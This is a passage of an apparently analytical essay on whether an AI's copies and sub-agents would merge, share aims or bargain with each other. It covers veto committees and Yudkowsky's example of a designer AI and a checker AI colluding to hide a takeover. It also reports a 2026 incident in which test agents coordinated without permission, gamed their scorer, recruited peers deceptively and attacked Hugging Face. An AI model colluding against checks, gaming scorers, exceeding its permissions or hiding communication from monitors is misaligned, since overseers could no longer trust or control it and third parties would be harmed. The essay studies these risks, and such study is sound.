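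Copies also have an advantage over the generals. Halpern and Moses note that some facts are common knowledge among members of a community, such as the meaning of a red light among drivers. The equivalent for processors is information they were all given before they joined the system. Forked copies can have a lot of this common knowledge, since each knows what the other knew before the fork. Similarly, the generals wouldn't have needed a messenger if they had agreed to attack at dawn before they parted and nothing had changed overnight.

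Uncertainty about messages is a weak reason to expect copies to stay distinct. It prevents perfectly coordinated action, but copies can pool nearly everything they learn without perfect coordination.

### Whether to merge completely

Sotala and Valpola describe merging as a matter of degree. At one end, two minds exchange information occasionally. One mind could also copy another's memories while keeping its own way of thinking. With a closer connection, several trains of thought could run at once and draw on the same knowledge. At the other end, the minds share a single train of thought, as the two halves of a brain normally do. For AI copies, these four degrees would correspond roughly to sending messages, sharing files, sharing weights while keeping separate contexts, and going back to a single instance.

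If merging took no effort, a system might seem to have no reason to keep its copies separate. A merged mind would have both sets of notes, so it could do whatever either copy could and also notice connections that neither would have seen. Parfit's student loses nothing when he remembers both calculations. On this view, copies stay different only as long as the effort of merging them outweighs the benefits.

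The opposing view is that copies are valuable because they differ. In Sotala's example of an airliner's crew, the other pilots hear air traffic control give the captain a new altitude and start adjusting the plane before he has finished replying. If he mishears, he can ask the co-pilot. The crew act almost as one system, but the correction is possible only because two people listened separately. Similarly, a copy that has spent three weeks on algebra can check an analytic proof without having absorbed the assumptions behind it. If it fully merged with the copy that wrote the proof, it would have the same blind spots.

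Different experiences are a good reason to keep some copies apart, but a weaker reason to avoid merging. A system can save both copies before merging them and restart the saved versions when it needs an independent opinion. Sotala and Valpola make a similar suggestion for people who are afraid of losing their identity, who could let a copy merge while the original carried on. A saved copy uses storage but no processors, and it stops learning.

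Specialised skills are harder to preserve. If Hanson's lawyer and engineer merged into a generalist who was worse at both jobs, the organisation would lose skills it used every day. But that loss is a drawback of merging, and it might disappear in a model large enough to hold both skills without weakening either.

The claim that differences last only while merging is too difficult becomes true by definition if every reason for staying apart counts as a difficulty. It is more interesting as a prediction that copies will merge more as technology improves. That seems likely where the obstacle is a slow cable or a small context. It is less likely where the obstacle is delay, because the speed of light won't change and the same delay feels longer to a faster thinker. Two copies on opposite sides of the Earth that think a million times as fast as we do will always be at least 18.5 hours out of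 date with each other, in their own time, unless they slow down.

Copies might remain separate minds even if they shared their knowledge. Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme case in which groups of minds have exchanged almost every memory they can and remain distinct only because they want different things.

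## Would separate sub-agents keep to one aim?

Minds with the same knowledge can still work against each other if they have different aims. A system that creates a sub-agent able to learn and decide has to make sure the sub-agent pursues the right aim. Researchers call this the alignment problem when people face it with AI. An AI that created other agents would face the same problem, which might lead it to work alone even where helpers would be useful.

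### The AI's own alignment problem

According to Lawfare, which published *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026), Salib thinks AI systems will hesitate to improve themselves for the same reason that people find it hard to align them. The paper opposes the standard account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly until nobody can control it. In that account, the AI does so because better capabilities are useful for almost any goal. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues similarly that an agent about as intelligent as a person would realise that its improved version might have other goals, so it wouldn't create a more powerful agent without a guarantee that the new agent would share its goals.

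Sub-agents pose a milder problem than self-improvement in some ways. They needn't be more capable than the system that creates them, and that system is still there to watch them. But creating a sub-agent leaves at least two agents, which could compete for the same processors, whereas self-improvement may leave only one.

Demanding a guarantee seems too strict. People are building AI systems whose aims they can't guarantee, because they expect to benefit or fear that a rival will get there first. An AI could weigh the risk similarly. Suppose a sub-agent would save 10 days of work but has a 1% chance of pursuing something else, which would set the system back 500 days. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500, or 5 days, so the sub-agent is worth creating. If the system would lose 2,000 days instead, the expected loss rises to 20 days, and the sub-agent is no longer worth creating. The system can often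 limit the damage by giving the sub-agent less access, for example by letting it read files but not change them.

The risk also depends on what kind of agent the system creates. *truepath's shortform* asks whether an intelligent AI would refuse to improve itself for fear of changing its goals. A commenter replied that an AI would probably find it much easier to keep its aims while extending its own abilities than to align a completely new kind of intelligence. Keeping the same aims should be easier still when a system only copies itself. If it makes a copy to check a lemma for ten minutes, the copy starts with the same weights, context and goal, and stops before much can change. The system has nearly as much reason to trust this copy as to trust itself ten minutes from now.

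That trust is less justified if the copy's aims depend on its experience. Suppose two copies are told to find the most illuminating proof of the open conjecture. After a month of algebra, one may find algebraic proofs the most illuminating, while the other has come to prefer analytic ones. They would then choose different proofs, even though both are still following the original instruction. Hanson's doubt about separating a mind's values from its skills applies here.

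Aims that refer to "me", such as keeping oneself running, set even perfect copies against each other, because each copy applies them to itself. A system that wanted to be the one to prove a conjecture would have to restate its aim before copying itself, so that every copy wanted somebody to prove it.

Continued training can also change a sub-agent's aims. If the lead agent rewards every report it accepts, the sub-agent may learn to write reports that get accepted, whether or not they are true. Developers can make the same mistake when they train a model on people's approval.

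Working alone doesn't prevent this kind of drift. A single mind that thinks and trains for a month may also end up with different aims. The outcome could be just as bad by its original standards, even though it won't have to compete with another instance that kept the original aims.

Exact copies are the easiest sub-agents to align, and testing one shows a lot about the rest. Shulman's plan to staff an army with copies of one tested mind relies on this. Models with different training are harder to align and have to be tested separately, so they may carry more risk, but they are also the most likely to notice something the system has missed.

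### Bargains between superintelligences

Agents with different aims might still act together. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) claims that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. He is criticising the idea that people could stay safe by playing AIs off against each other.

In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the design for hidden dangers. Secretly, the designer wants only staples and the checker wants only paperclips. The designer could hide something in the design that would let it take over the universe. The checker gains nothing either by reporting this or by keeping quiet and letting the designer turn everything into staples.

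The designer can change that by committing to share half the universe with any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. It doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips. But the checker has to be able to verify the commitment, because after the takeover the designer would have no other reason to share. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could do this by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably is, and that human-level intelligences couldn't. In a simpler version, the design contains the code of a new superintelligence, and the checker can see from the code that it would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

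The two AIs would then carry out one plan, even though they would still want different things. In the functional sense, they would be two minds with a joint policy.

Yudkowsky's example depends on one AI being able to verify another's promise. He writes that nobody knows what is going on inside today's neural networks, but he expects superintelligences to be much better at reading them. An AI that could verify another's promise by reading its network could presumably also check a new sub-agent's aims before starting it, and so largely avoid the problem Salib describes. If it couldn't check those aims, it would probably have trouble verifying the promise too. The two arguments therefore seem to apply to AIs at different levels of ability, though verifying one promise may be easier than verifying everything an agent wants.

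A system that created a sub-agent with the wrong aims would lose a lot even if the two could bargain reliably. In Yudkowsky's example, each AI gives up half the universe. A system that expected to share with its sub-agent would still have a reason not to create it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart*, a page on the book's website, explains why Sable has no equals. One reason is that they expect some AI to cross an important threshold before the rest. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more but explodes if it produces 1.02. Another is that a story about factions of AIs would be harder to write. They add that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan to gain power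 at humanity's expense.

That assumes the collection can agree on a plan and carry it out. People may lose whether they face one mind or many, but it doesn't follow that the two would be equally good at solving a hard problem.

### A committee with vetoes

Agents that can't read each other's code can still make ordinary agreements. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a group of agents could remain divided without wasting anything, but later changed his mind.

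Economists often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that has no such function. One member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza, and the other only about having mushrooms. Both have to agree to any change. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, but they won't then swap one topping for the other, because the member who would lose their topping vetoes the swap.

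The committee therefore has incomplete preferences, since it doesn't rank pepperoni against mushrooms and keeps whichever it has. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth for free, but this committee refuses. Nobody can exploit it by getting it to pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the topping it started with.

In this kind of committee, each member ranks the options, and the committee accepts a change only if no member objects. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options, though more complicated preferences may require more members.

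He thought financial markets work this way. A market's behaviour depends partly on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and the traders never decide to redistribute it. An AI system could work the same way. If a security sub-agent and a speed sub-agent can each veto changes to a program, the system may keep whichever version it wrote first, whether that is slow and secure or fast and less secure.

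A system that can be described as a committee doesn't necessarily contain several agents. It might lack a preference between two options because it doesn't have enough information to compare them.

### Why the members would sign a contract

Soares convinced Wentworth that such a committee would do better by giving up some of its vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the argument with another pizza example. John and David have to share a pizza, and both like sausage most and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive several random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto any swap.

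John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni, which they could reach in two swaps. Under the contract, a random draw, made once before the offers arrive, decides whether each must give up his veto. They choose the probabilities so that they are as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

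Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. Without a contract, they end up with anchovy only if the first offer is anchovy and neither of the others is sausage:

1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64

If only John gives up his veto, the chance of anchovy rises to 13/64. If both give up their vetoes, it falls to 7/64. So John should always give up his, and David should give up his with probability d, where

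13(1 − d) + 7d = 9

which makes d equal to 2/3.

| Final topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without the contract | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni three times in 64 and leaves the other chances unchanged. Each man gains 3/64 of a point on average. If both gave up their vetoes without a draw, John would gain 7/64 and David only 1/64. With a different mix of offers, David could lose. The draw ensures that both gain, however much David likes anchovy.

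After the draw, the pair behave like one agent. If David has given up his veto, they rank the toppings as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he has kept it, the ranking is the same except that pepperoni and anchovy are tied.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members of a committee can all gain by making a contract whenever the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. The members would therefore keep making contracts until the committee had a single utility function. If this is right, it is also a problem for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, because such a system might change itself to make its preferences complete.

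Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that their argument is rigorous, and they list several weaknesses. One is that John and David need the same beliefs about which offers will come. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, they may not find probabilities that both consider attractive. Bets or insurance might solve this. The weakness is still serious for sub-agents, because a separate mind is most useful when it has information the others lack, and minds with different information will often have different beliefs.

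The contract also needs enforcement. Once the pair have swapped mushroom for anchovy, David has what he likes best apart from sausage, and he would rather keep his veto. A lead agent that controls its sub-agents' permissions could hold him to the contract, but a group without a leader would need another way to enforce it.

Judging by real markets, such contracts are hard to arrange. Most economists deny that a typical market acts like one agent with one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell reply that somebody should then be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. Traders have had a long time to do this, so if many contracts are still missing, they probably cost more to arrange than they are worth. Superintelligent agents might arrange them more cheaply.

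A successful contract gives the sub-agents one aim, but that aim is a compromise between what each of them wants. It may differ from the aim of the system that created them.

### Ngo's comparison of one AI and a collective

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work, because its members might have conflicting goals. But he also thought competition among the members could have the opposite effect and push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Similarly, competition between companies has made humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees, though no company set out to harm them.

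He hoped that a collective would be easier to understand than a single AGI, because its members would have to pass information in a standard language, whereas a single AGI's modules could develop private ways of communicating. Developers could make the collective easier to understand by limiting how much data its members exchange. A commenter pointed out that such limits could backfire, because they would encourage members not only to send just what matters but also to compress it, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

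A collective would also be more flexible. Part of its thinking happens through its rules for debating or dividing up work, and it could redesign those rules itself. A single AGI could rearrange its modules less easily, because training would have fitted them tightly together. Flexibility should help the collective work better, but the group may be organised differently a month after developers test it.

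A single AGI would be easier to retrain than a collective. If its developers wanted it to have new goals, they could train it on a new objective as before. In a collective, it is hard to tell how much credit each member deserves for a joint result. Ngo cites research by Sunehag and colleagues on how this interferes with training. Suppose one of the two crate-pushing robots starts learning a better grip. Its early attempts hinder its partner, the team's reward falls, and the robot learns to stop trying. An AI that wanted to correct its own sub-agents could have the same difficulty.

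Ngo concluded that the danger would depend mostly on how developers trained the individual members, and that it wasn't clear which design was safer for a given kind of training. In the comments, another reader doubted that making an AI less goal-directed would make it safer, because he expected most kinds of AGI to be unsafe.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

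Most of these agents had the same weights. About 95% ran on one internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the internal model was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

Each agent had its own test task. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents looked for a way to fool the automated program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. A trick that worked for one agent would probably have worked for the rest, so they had good reason to cooperate even if each cared only about its own score.

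Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped their peers when this didn't benefit their own task, and didn't leave the work to others. This looks like the loyalty of members of Shulman's superorganisms. However, some of these agents may have given up little. Agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those that had nearly used up their budget, and one told its target that the target had already lost its chance to score.

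The group was also fairly well organised. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed parts of their assignments on. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. Coordination sometimes failed and led to conflicts.

Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active at the time of the attack and had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them joined quickly. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join, but this is weak evidence that the group was divided, because many of them probably weren't active at the right time and so can't be counted as refusing.

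A few agents objected. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and another that had helped start the attack but vetoed a plan to go further. So the agents didn't all make the same decisions, although most had the same weights.

The incident is good evidence that separately started agents can form a group with a common project, without reading each other's code or making binding contracts. But the project wasn't the one they had been given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. For an AI that creates sub-agents, this would be worse than sub-agents with conflicting aims, because they would be working together on the wrong project.

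It's harder to say why the agents cooperated. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of their cooperation, but the investigators didn't look into this. They also couldn't run the internal model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack.

The incident can't show how a superintelligence's sub-agents would behave. These agents were much less capable, and the investigation covered only days, so their aims had little time to diverge. They also faced the same obstacle, and one solution could have helped them all. A task in which only one of them could succeed would be a harder test of their unity.
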